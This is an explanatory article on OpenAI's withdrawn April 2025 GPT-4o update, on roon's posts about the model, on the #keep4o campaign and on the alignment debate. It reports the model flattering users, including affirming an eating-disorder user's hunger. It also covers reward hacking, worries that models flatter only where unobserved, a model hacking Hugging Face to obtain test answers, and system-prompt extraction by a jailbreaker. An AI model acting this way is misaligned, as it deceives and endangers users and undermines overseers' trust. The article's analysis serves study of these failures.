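# Roon on GPT-4o's sycophancy and chatbots optimized for engagement

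## The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Roon (@tszzl) is a pseudonymous poster on X whom many people in the technology industry read. In *roon's Heroic Duty*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around the end of 2024, the hosts introduced him as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He said he did not speak for the company, but one of the hosts, Nathan Labenz, valued the conversation for its insight into how people at OpenAI think. Roon's posts about OpenAI products draw attention for much the same reason.

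In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Roon commented on the episode and later on the model itself. His posts are short, and he assumes the reader knows what happened. Most of what outsiders know comes from two explanations OpenAI published within a week of starting the withdrawal.

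OpenAI and its critics both called the behavior sycophancy, which means a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The online slang term is "glazing". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* has a narrower definition that includes a cause. It defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, and that may do so by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers.

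In a silly example from AInauten's *Why AI Chatbots Agree With You Even When You're Wrong*, a user pitched a "turd-on-a-stick" business and ChatGPT called the idea "genius". DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more serious case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including a line praising "the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

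### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25, which it now gives as the update's date. Its staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

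OpenAI's Sunday night change to ChatGPT's system prompt was a stopgap, because the fault lay in the trained model, which the company had to replace. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI posted that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, compares the two versions using text that a well-known jailbreaker, @elder_plinius, had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line, which had briefly seemed to explain the problem, had not caused it, and other observers reported that the line was much older than the update.

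OpenAI published its first explanation on April 29. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had set out to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective", had focused too much on short-term feedback, and had ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had put anything about the matter on its news site. He much preferred the longer account that OpenAI published on May 2. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was a bug in an AI's personality.

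### How OpenAI trains an update

In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to it, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. According to the May 2 account, OpenAI makes each update by taking a base model already trained on a large body of text and training it further in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write answers, and rates each answer with one or more scores, called reward signals. Training then makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. When the scores are based on people's judgments of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

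OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and it tells them not to be sycophantic. OpenAI said that the set of signals and their relative weights shape a model's final behavior, and that choosing the right set is difficult.

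OpenAI's teams develop many small changes to the training process and test them separately. They then combine the ones that look good into a single model and evaluate it for launch.

### How thumbs data could tip the balance

The April update combined several such changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That defense is fair for thumbs-down ratings, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a person may give it for a correct answer or for a pleasant one. OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

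OpenAI's central claim is that the changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not describe that signal or publish any weights, so invented numbers are the easiest way to show the mechanism.

Suppose that a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs. The flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on thumbs. Let thumbs data have weight *w*, which leaves the primary signal with weight 1 − *w*. The totals are then:

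- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two scores are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, that is, at *w* = 0.375. Training pushes the model toward candor below that weight and toward flattery above it. At *w* = 0.35 the candid answer scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.64, while at *w* = 0.40 the flattering answer leads by the same 0.02. Training can favor flattery even if nobody wants a flattering model and thumbs data is the smaller of the two signals. In practice the crossing point would differ from prompt to prompt, so putting more weight on thumbs data would make the model flattering in some kinds of conversation before others.

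The same invented case shows why testing the changes one at a time might miss the problem. With *w* at 0.3, the candid answer still wins, 0.68 to 0.62. If another change to the training made the primary signal slightly more lenient, the flattering answer might score 0.6 on it instead of 0.5. That change would be harmless by itself, because without thumbs data the candid answer would still win, 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer wins, 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI described something similar when it wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

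OpenAI's two explanations are not fully consistent. On April 29 it said it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to teach its models. Three days later it described a reward signal based on those ratings as an addition in this update. The second explanation surprised Willison, because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years and this appeared to be the first time it had used them in this way. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had earlier used the ratings in training in some other way, but it did not say so.

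The second explanation still implies the "short-term" part of the first, because people rate an answer when they read it. Someone who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up right away, and has little reason to change the rating when the plan fails months later.

ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, may have played a smaller part. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not explain how memory would do this, but one plausible explanation is that a record of someone's opinions gives the model more to agree with. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, took OpenAI's statement only as a sign that memory might be part of the cause.

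OpenAI wrote this diagnosis of its own product within a week of the rollback and called it an "early assessment". It did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, which would settle the matter. The account is plausible, and it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. Still, the claim that thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift is a judgment by people who could see the training runs, and outsiders cannot check it.

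### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI tests a new model in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations run it on prepared datasets that cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talk to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in early 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their behavior with that of users of the old one.

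Offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some designers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and no one specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, although that research was not yet part of the launch process.

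OpenAI had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease. It relied on the results and launched the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He is right about the order of events, but the testers had given their colleagues little to go on. Holding back a launch because a model feels slightly off, when its users appear to like it, takes either a rule requiring it or unusual nerve, and OpenAI had no such rule.

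The A/B test had a deeper weakness. The update's reward included thumbs ratings, and A/B tests count those too, along with measures such as users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether it earned them with better answers or with praise. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was sound, and to some extent it measured the sycophancy itself. This follows from OpenAI's description, but the company did not spell it out. It said only that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how the model was doing on sycophancy.

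The safety evaluations missed it for another reason. They mainly tested whether the model would refuse a user who wanted to do harm, but a sycophantic model can hurt a user who means no harm to anyone. OpenAI did have tests for some other kinds of misbehavior, such as hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress and not to stop a launch.

### What OpenAI promised to change

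In its April 29 post, OpenAI promised to use training and system prompts to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy, and to change how it handles feedback so that long-term satisfaction is weighted heavily. It also said users would get more control, including a choice of several default personalities, and that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the model's default behavior.

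The promises of May 2 had more to do with who can stop a launch, and on what grounds. OpenAI said that it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
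- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The first of these is the one that would have mattered in April, because it adds the rule that was missing. The last addresses the simpler complaint that users had little to tell them what had changed in ChatGPT, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it. The company also admitted that it had been slow to notice how many people now came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote that this use had not been a primary focus and would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

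OpenAI proposed to weigh users' approval differently, over a longer period, and to check the results more carefully. It did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

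## What roon has said about GPT-4o

Only a few of roon's posts about GPT-4o survive in reliable copies, and only one dates from the weeks around the rollback. None mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, A/B tests or engagement, so they contain no direct judgment of the training choices that OpenAI blamed for the April update.

This record has gaps partly because roon deletes posts, so he may have written some that don't appear here. In *Read the Roon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him explaining that he would never post secrets and that he deletes posts when he thinks people are likely to misread them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, copies out exchanges from X because they otherwise disappear. Much of what remains of roon's commentary comes from bloggers like him, and some comes from a users' campaign that regards roon as an enemy.

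### Spring 2025: the theories in Connor Leahy's inbox

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and often criticizes the large AI developers, was used to strangers sending him "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness". After the flattering update, he reported receiving at least ten times as many per day as usual, though he called this "purely anecdotal". The obvious explanation was that ChatGPT had been telling amateurs they had made a breakthrough, and they were now writing to experts about it.

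Roon replied: "Not clear to me this is bad."

"This" most naturally refers to the flood of theories. Roon did not defend the flattery or the update in the reply, and stopped short of calling the flood good. Roon gave no reasons, so anyone defending the remark has to supply their own.

A reasonable defense is that Leahy's count of messages doesn't show whether the theories were worse than before or whether writing one harmed anyone. Speculating about consciousness is a harmless hobby for most people, and some may need only a little encouragement to read further and write an idea up properly. The emails are a nuisance to people like Leahy, but they can delete one in seconds. Some new ideas are also far more valuable than others, so one good theory might justify reading a great many bad ones. A chatbot that persuaded a talented but timid outsider to write to an expert would have done some good.

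Mowshowitz accepted part of this. He wrote that ten times as many theories would not be obviously bad if the new ones came from the same pool as the old. He was confident that they did not, and he blamed adverse selection, the economists' term for when an offer mainly attracts the people one least wants to accept it. He did not explain the mechanism, but a candid model would already encourage someone with a promising theory. Because a flattering model encourages everyone, the correspondents it adds are mostly people whom a candid answer would have put off.

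Invented numbers can illustrate how much the difference in quality matters. Suppose Leahy used to receive ten theories a day, and 1 in 100 was worthwhile. He had to read 100 theories, or ten days' worth, to find a good one. The update then adds 90 theories a day, of which only 1 in 10,000 is worthwhile. The daily supply of good theories rises from 0.1 to 0.109, but he must now read about 917 theories (100 ÷ 0.109) to find one.

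If he reads everything, he does ten times the work for 9 percent more good theories. If he has time for only ten a day and picks them at random, he is worse off, because he finds a good one about every 92 days instead of every ten. If the 90 extra theories came from the original pool, one in every 100 would still be good, and he would do as well as before on ten a day. Mowshowitz was willing to grant this last case.

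Nobody sampled Leahy's inbox, so the gap in quality is a guess, though probably a correct one. The example also assumes that he has to read the theories in full to sort them. An expert can often recognize a hopeless letter from its first paragraph, which would greatly reduce the work. But a chatbot tidies the prose and supplies the right vocabulary, which removes some of the signs an expert would look for. Mowshowitz has the better argument, at least about the inbox.

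The exchange leaves out the people who sent the emails, who may have had more at stake. Someone who spends a month on a worthless theory because ChatGPT called it profound has lost more than the expert who deletes the email. Some senders may have enjoyed the month, but for others the theory may have been an early sign of the kind of trouble that worried OpenAI's own staff by the summer.

### August 2025: "the long tail"

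Roon sounded much less relaxed in August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored access within about two days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is about the backlash.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted a reflection that he described as his current thinking, not yet OpenAI's position. He wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake, and that some users seemed more attached to particular models than people had been to earlier technologies. He did not want a model to reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He worried more about subtler cases, such as a user who feels better after each conversation while ChatGPT nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, or one who wants to use it less but feels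 unable to. Heavy use did not trouble him as long as people were growing more satisfied with their lives over the years.

Roon quoted Altman's post and added that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me". The long tail is the rare and unusual conversations, which add up to a large number across hundreds of millions of users. Roon wrote that strange things were happening on a scale he "didn't appreciate before the attempted deprecation of the model". (Deprecation means withdrawing a product.) He did not say what the strange things were, how many he had seen, or whether he was drawing on anything beyond what users had sent him or posted publicly.

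In a second post he gave the example of direct messages he had been receiving that asked him to bring back GPT-4o. Many of them, he said, were "clearly written by 4o", which he found "a bit hair raising". Kellogg (2025) preserved both posts in a Bluesky thread, along with a reply from another X user, kache: "that's the scary thing they weren't written by 4o". Kache presumably meant that people had talked to the model for so long that they had begun to write like it. Kellogg thought kache might have a point.

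Roon was judging by style, and neither he nor kache offered any way to check. If he was right, the explanation could be ordinary, since users who want a persuasive message often ask a chatbot to draft it. Roon did not write that GPT-4o was campaigning for its own survival, and a model that drafts a plea on request is doing what the user asked. The messages are unsettling because the senders were relying on the model even to explain why they needed it, and the reader could not easily tell how much of the feeling was the senders' own.

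### November 2025: "I hope it dies soon"

Roon made his best-known remark about the model on November 6, 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The English wording comes from the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), which the #keep4o movement issued three months later. The campaign is hostile to roon, but it had little reason to invent a quotation that thousands of its supporters could have checked, and the remark is consistent with the rest of the record. In November 2025, the technology news site The Decoder also reported that an OpenAI developer had called GPT-4o "misaligned". It did not name the developer, who may well have been roon.

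Alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend or what is good for people. "Insufficiently aligned" is a judgment of degree and is milder than "misaligned", which can suggest that a model's aims are entirely wrong. Roon did not say which behavior he had in mind or what standard GPT-4o had failed to meet. In the second half of the sentence, he expressed a wish rather than announcing anything.

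The campaign described the post as an attack on "a user in clear emotional distress" going through "digital bereavement". It did not reproduce what the user had written, so it is hard to tell whether roon was answering a plea, an argument or an insult. The quoted sentence is about the model and does not mention the user. Still, people who said they were grieving for GPT-4o were bound to take "I hope it dies soon" personally, and roon could have foreseen that, since he had been reading their messages since August.

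Supporters of #keep4o called it a deliberate act of hostility and a signal that OpenAI wanted to eradicate human connection instead of aligning its models with human needs. They also saw it as part of a pattern. They said that a week later, another OpenAI employee had ChatGPT analyze a subscriber's tone and posted the result, which described the subscriber as "frustrated, dismissive, and resentful". The campaign eventually demanded a signed public apology from OpenAI's leadership, in part for its staff's mockery of vulnerable users.

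The timing of roon's post invited suspicion. According to the campaign, Altman had said on October 29 that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, and eight days later roon, a well-known employee, was hoping it would. The post looked prophetic when OpenAI announced the retirement in January 2026. But one researcher's dislike of a product is weak evidence of a company's plans, and even weaker evidence that the company opposes human connection. The complaint about roon's manners is stronger, because he was talking about his employer's paying customers.

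Anger at OpenAI was high in any case. When the company invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit that month, the thread drew over 1,300 downvotes and more than 1,200 comments, only a small fraction of which staff answered. The Decoder attributed much of the frustration to OpenAI silently redirecting some GPT-4o conversations to other models for safety reasons.

Some users went further and threatened OpenAI's employees, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a machine-made summary of a technology talk show from November 10. Many of the messages appeared to be AI-generated. The summary attributes this account to Rune Kvist of AIUC, a different company. But transcription software could easily turn "roon" into "Rune", and the detail about AI-written messages closely matches roon's August post. If roon was the source, the summary adds the threats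 to what he had already described but does not independently confirm that AI wrote the messages. The discussion then turned to the larger worry that far more persuasive systems might one day run such campaigns themselves.

### 2026: the hornets' nest and the machine god

Roon's next response listed in the campaign's press release came on February 8, 2026, five days before GPT-4o was due to leave ChatGPT. He posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which a heckler interrupts to beg for the model's return. When someone advised him to stop kicking the hornets' nest, he replied, "Just love kicking the hornets nest so much."

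The campaign took this as a public admission that he enjoyed mocking people in distress. He admitted only that he enjoyed provoking the campaign, which is less damning, although the two are hard to separate when many of the people he provoked say they are in distress. Another OpenAI employee had already advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the model's retirement. Roon's parody shows how he felt about the protest but adds nothing to his assessment of the model.

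In May 2026 he mentioned GPT-4o again in a post that was mainly about Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude. Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* quotes the post at length. Roon argued that Anthropic "loves and worships claude" and was letting the model shape the company. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT models do not inspire worship in the same way, "outside of 4o - on which pages of ink have been spilled already".

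He explained the difference by saying GPT has a soul "shaped like a tool", which people value as they might value a Porsche or a stone handaxe. A friend had told him she asked GPT the questions she would be embarrassed to ask Claude, because a tool does not judge. But he added that everyone also craves the guidance of a moral superior, and he compared such a guide to the "whispering earring", a magic earring in a short story that always gives good advice and whose wearers gradually stop thinking for themselves. He called the post a warning about relying on a single point of failure, and wrote that he wanted "the human pantheon rather than machine god".

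Roon's exception for GPT-4o implies that it did inspire something like worship, but he used the word loosely. When Amanda Askell of Anthropic objected that the things he had cited were not evidence of worship, roon agreed and said that he had "quite a low bar" for it. He conceded to another Anthropic employee that he had used some "poetic/rhetorical flourishes". Mowshowitz pointed out that parents obviously worship their children in roon's sense. The remark therefore implies that GPT-4o's users were unusually devoted to it, which the previous nine months had already made plain, but not that they were a cult.

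It also suggests a cause. If people do not worship the other GPT models because OpenAI shaped them as tools, then GPT-4o was presumably shaped less like one. Roon did not say what made the difference, and some people who replied disputed the contrast. Sasha Gusev, who had run a small experiment, said that GPT has clear, reproducible preferences and is just better at hiding them. Gail Weiner wrote that she had never felt more judged by a language model than when OpenAI introduced new guardrails for GPT.

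Roon did not address the risk that a model built to make people comfortable may not criticize their ideas when they need it to. His friend wanted a model that would not judge her, but someone with a bad business plan needs one that will judge the plan. GPT-4o was extremely uncritical in April 2025.

### Whether the posts are consistent

Roon's doubt about Leahy's inbox is compatible with his later wish for GPT-4o's death. In the spring he doubted that one effect of one update was bad, while in November he gave his opinion of the model as a whole. The two remarks also concerned different versions of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had withdrawn the April update within days.

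He also explained why he took a darker view. He said in August that he had not appreciated the scale of the strange interactions until OpenAI tried to withdraw the model and its users protested. What he wrote in the spring is therefore a poor guide to his later views.

The two posts are still somewhat in tension. A person who sends a stranger a universal theory of consciousness because ChatGPT admired it is a fair example of the long tail that later scared roon. If he had such people in mind in August, Leahy had seen an early sign of the problem and roon had dismissed it too quickly. If he was thinking only of users who could not bear to lose the model, the two posts are about different things. He never said what the strange things were, and his later posts do not return to the messages Leahy received.

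The May 2026 post also leaves unclear what roon had meant by "insufficiently aligned." The fault does not seem to be simply that GPT-4o inspired devotion. In the same post, he said that he respected the social force Claude had created and was "even somewhat in awe" of it, and although he warned of the danger, he did not call Claude badly aligned. He may have meant GPT-4o's flattery, its effect on fragile users, or both. A developer would have to fix these two faults in different ways.

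## Whether GPT-4o's flattery was an alignment failure

When roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025, he joined an argument that had started in the week of the rollback. Some critics thought that OpenAI had trained a model to pursue the wrong thing and that stronger models would do the same with worse results. OpenAI mostly treated the episode as a launch it should have stopped. Many of the model's admirers thought that its warmth had done them good and that it was insulting to call it "misaligned".

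### The rule the update broke

OpenAI (2025) published a new version of the Model Spec on April 11, two weeks before the update. Its section "Don't be sycophantic" says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The assistant may sympathize with the user's view on a factual question but should not change its answer just to agree. When a user asks for a critique, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

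The examples apply the rule more strictly than its wording suggests. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a "haiku" about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. A warm and quite specific compliment breaks the rule because it doesn't mention that the poem ignores the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. By that standard, GPT-4o clearly broke the rule when it called a turd on a stick a "genius" business idea.

In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Adler blamed the way developers train models to be helpful, and he doubted that telling a model not to flatter would fix the problem. Developers can only penalize the flattery they notice, so the model may learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Goldman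 also interviewed Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who had co-written a paper that classes sycophancy as a "form of misalignment". Koyejo thought that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

Adler's word "goals" is stronger than the evidence supports. Training made flattering answers more likely, which could leave a model with a habit of praising people without any aim of winning their approval. Such an aim would be a much worse problem, because the model would find new ways to win approval when OpenAI blocked the old ones, while a habit would show up in much the same way each time. Neither of OpenAI's two explanations helps determine whether GPT-4o had the habit or the aim.

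OpenAI has also never claimed that its models fully obey the Spec, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document partly as a target. Some gap between target and behavior is therefore normal, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the April update as an example of such a gap. But the update moved GPT-4o further from the target on sycophancy, which the Spec covers by name. In its first explanation, OpenAI itself promised steps to "realign the model's behavior".

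### The fear of worse to come

Mowshowitz worried more about what the flattery implied for stronger systems than about the flattery itself. He concluded that a problem fixed in one version may come back in the next, because the new reward signals had weakened an existing check on sycophancy. He also thought that a model rewarded enough for flattery might develop a general drive toward it that developers would find very hard to remove. One new test for sycophancy did not reassure him, because OpenAI would still test only for the faults it had thought of.

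He made a related argument about models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. As developers give a model more tasks, and harder ones, at least one is more likely to reward cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that each task has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of rewarding cheating. A set of 1,000 tasks then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one that does (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>), and a set of 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. One bad task among thousands might teach a model very little, but a more capable model is also better at finding the flaw and using it without being caught.

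On this view, the April flattery was a lucky failure because it was so crude that users noticed at once. A stronger model might win approval with poor work that looks good to users and testers.

A later LessWrong post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts GPT-4o as the first of three "warning shots" from OpenAI. The second was o3, whose written reasoning was often garbled, and the third was a model that hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The post blames all three on OpenAI's habit of applying more and more training pressure until a model's outward behavior looks right, while paying too little attention to what the model is learning underneath.

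The post's list of failures has held up better than its explanation for them. A commenter agreed that the flattery and the hack were extremely serious but argued that o3 did not belong on the list, since there was little evidence that OpenAI had trained against its reasoning. The post also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, but its author later added a note saying that a prediction that Claude was better had failed and that readers should discount the rest of the post accordingly. If Anthropic has the same problem, OpenAI's attitude does not explain much.

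### The case that it was a bad launch

The opposing argument is that training often produces faulty models, and a careful company finds the faults before its customers do. This fault was obvious within days and easy to reverse, and the missing test for sycophancy would not have been hard to write.

OpenAI saw it roughly this way too. The company admitted that it reviewed a model's general behavior less rigorously than the safety risks it already tracked, and it promised to close that gap by blocking launches over behavior problems. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also linked the crisis to a lax release process and called this OpenAI's least transparent release in a while. Even Adler welcomed OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy tests, and he hoped the company would now write tests for every goal in the Spec.

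Better tests would probably have stopped the April update, but they would not explain why training produced the flattery. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, put part of the blame on training. According to Georgetown Law, she told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback. Adler also worries that a model may learn to flatter only in situations the tests don't cover. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that it relies on real-world use to find subtler problems. Relying on users this way may be tolerable when the problem is an irritating tone, but it is much less so when the users who find the problem are in a fragile state.

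John Pressman, a commentator on language models, thought that outsiders could not settle the question because OpenAI's account had too little detail to distinguish a "deployment booboo" from a "five alarm fire". OpenAI might have been careless, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution. Carelessness would be less worrying, because a company can stop being careless, whereas a fault that gets past every reasonable precaution will probably return.

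Mowshowitz agreed that outsiders knew little about how the flattery had got into the model, but he thought they knew enough to condemn the launch. He seems right on both points. Only OpenAI has the training records, and launching the model was a mistake whatever caused the flattery.

### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 in response to the #keep4o campaign. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". In the same post, dated January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that it had built what those users valued into newer models, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

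OpenAI did not say what the 0.1 percent was a percentage of. The #keep4o movement took it to mean all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. If that is right, about 800,000 people a day were choosing the model. If, for illustration, one user in twenty could select it, those 800,000 would be 2 percent of the people who had the choice, still a small minority but twenty times the share OpenAI announced.

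OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o on February 13, 641 days after the model's release, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Business and education customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The campaign mainly argues that critics mistake support for flattery. It describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" that helped autistic and other neurodivergent people organize their thoughts, and helped disabled people save energy for other parts of their lives. It also accuses OpenAI of bad faith for selling people a companion and then calling them unwell for growing attached to it. When the company launched GPT-4o, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

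Many users also objected to someone else deciding what was good for them. Lai quotes one who compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". A person who has used a model for a year knows things about its effects that no evaluation measures, and calling the model "misaligned" can be a way of not listening to that person.

The campaign's evidence is weaker than its argument. The campaign surveyed 604 self-selected users and reported that 75 percent had more human connection in their lives because of GPT-4o, and that only 1 percent had become worse off socially. Among those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47 percent said their therapists approved, and none said their therapists disapproved. People who had stopped using the model or been harmed by it had little reason to answer a survey for a campaign to save it. The campaign also compared the benefits to those of antidepressants,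 whose effects researchers measure in trials with control groups.

Academic studies of the campaign give a better picture of what its supporters wanted. *AI Model Shutdowns Prompt Emotional Responses and User Protests*, an unsigned summary of Lai's study of 1,482 posts, reports that about 27 percent of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o and roughly 13 percent mentioned relying on it for work. The campaign cites the same study as proof of "neurological" bereavement, which an analysis of posts cannot establish.

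Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort them into categories. About 40 percent of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count under two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
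| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but most of the posts that gave reasons did not mention it, so calling the campaign a mass delusion is unfair. The figures cover only what people posted under the campaign's hashtag, though, and cannot show whether the model was good for them.

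Some researchers regard users' attachment itself as the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its withdrawal. That is possible, and it would be a serious problem in a more capable system. But the warning does not work well as an argument against #keep4o, because it treats every defense of the model as further evidence against it, even though people also protest when a company discontinues a good product.

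### The lawsuits

The most serious claims against GPT-4o are in lawsuits. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed together in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

These are allegations, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. To prove them, plaintiffs would have to show what the model wrote and that it changed what happened to a person who may already have been in trouble. If the allegations are true, though, the fault went beyond the update OpenAI withdrew. That update was in ChatGPT for only a few days, too short for a long relationship with a chatbot, so a bad launch decision in April would explain little of the harm.

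### The campaign in late 2026

The campaign was still active in October 2026, although it was asking for less. 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on the campaign's main petition, an April 2025 appeal to OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available. A February 2026 petition for OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for noncommercial research had 472 signatures. On February 28, about thirty people had held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

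In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights under an open license. It argued that OpenAI itself had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action in its safety report. If OpenAI would not release the weights, the coalition wanted a promise that it would not delete the model. OpenAI had not replied by October 11, and was about to withdraw the oldest version still available to developers.

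The coalition asked for the March 2025 version, which predates the flattering update, so at least some of GPT-4o's most loyal users are not defending the behavior that OpenAI withdrew. They want the model's warmth. Whether a developer can train for warmth without also getting flattery is partly an empirical question.

### Aligned with what?

Much of the disagreement is about what a model should be aligned with. If the standard is the developer's stated intent, the April update failed, and OpenAI agrees. But OpenAI lets users change part of that standard. Its *Model Spec* assigns the rule against sycophancy to the "User" level, and the October edition (2025) says users can explicitly override rules at that level. Someone who asks for nothing but encouragement may get it, within limits. The April model, however, flattered people who had asked for an honest opinion.

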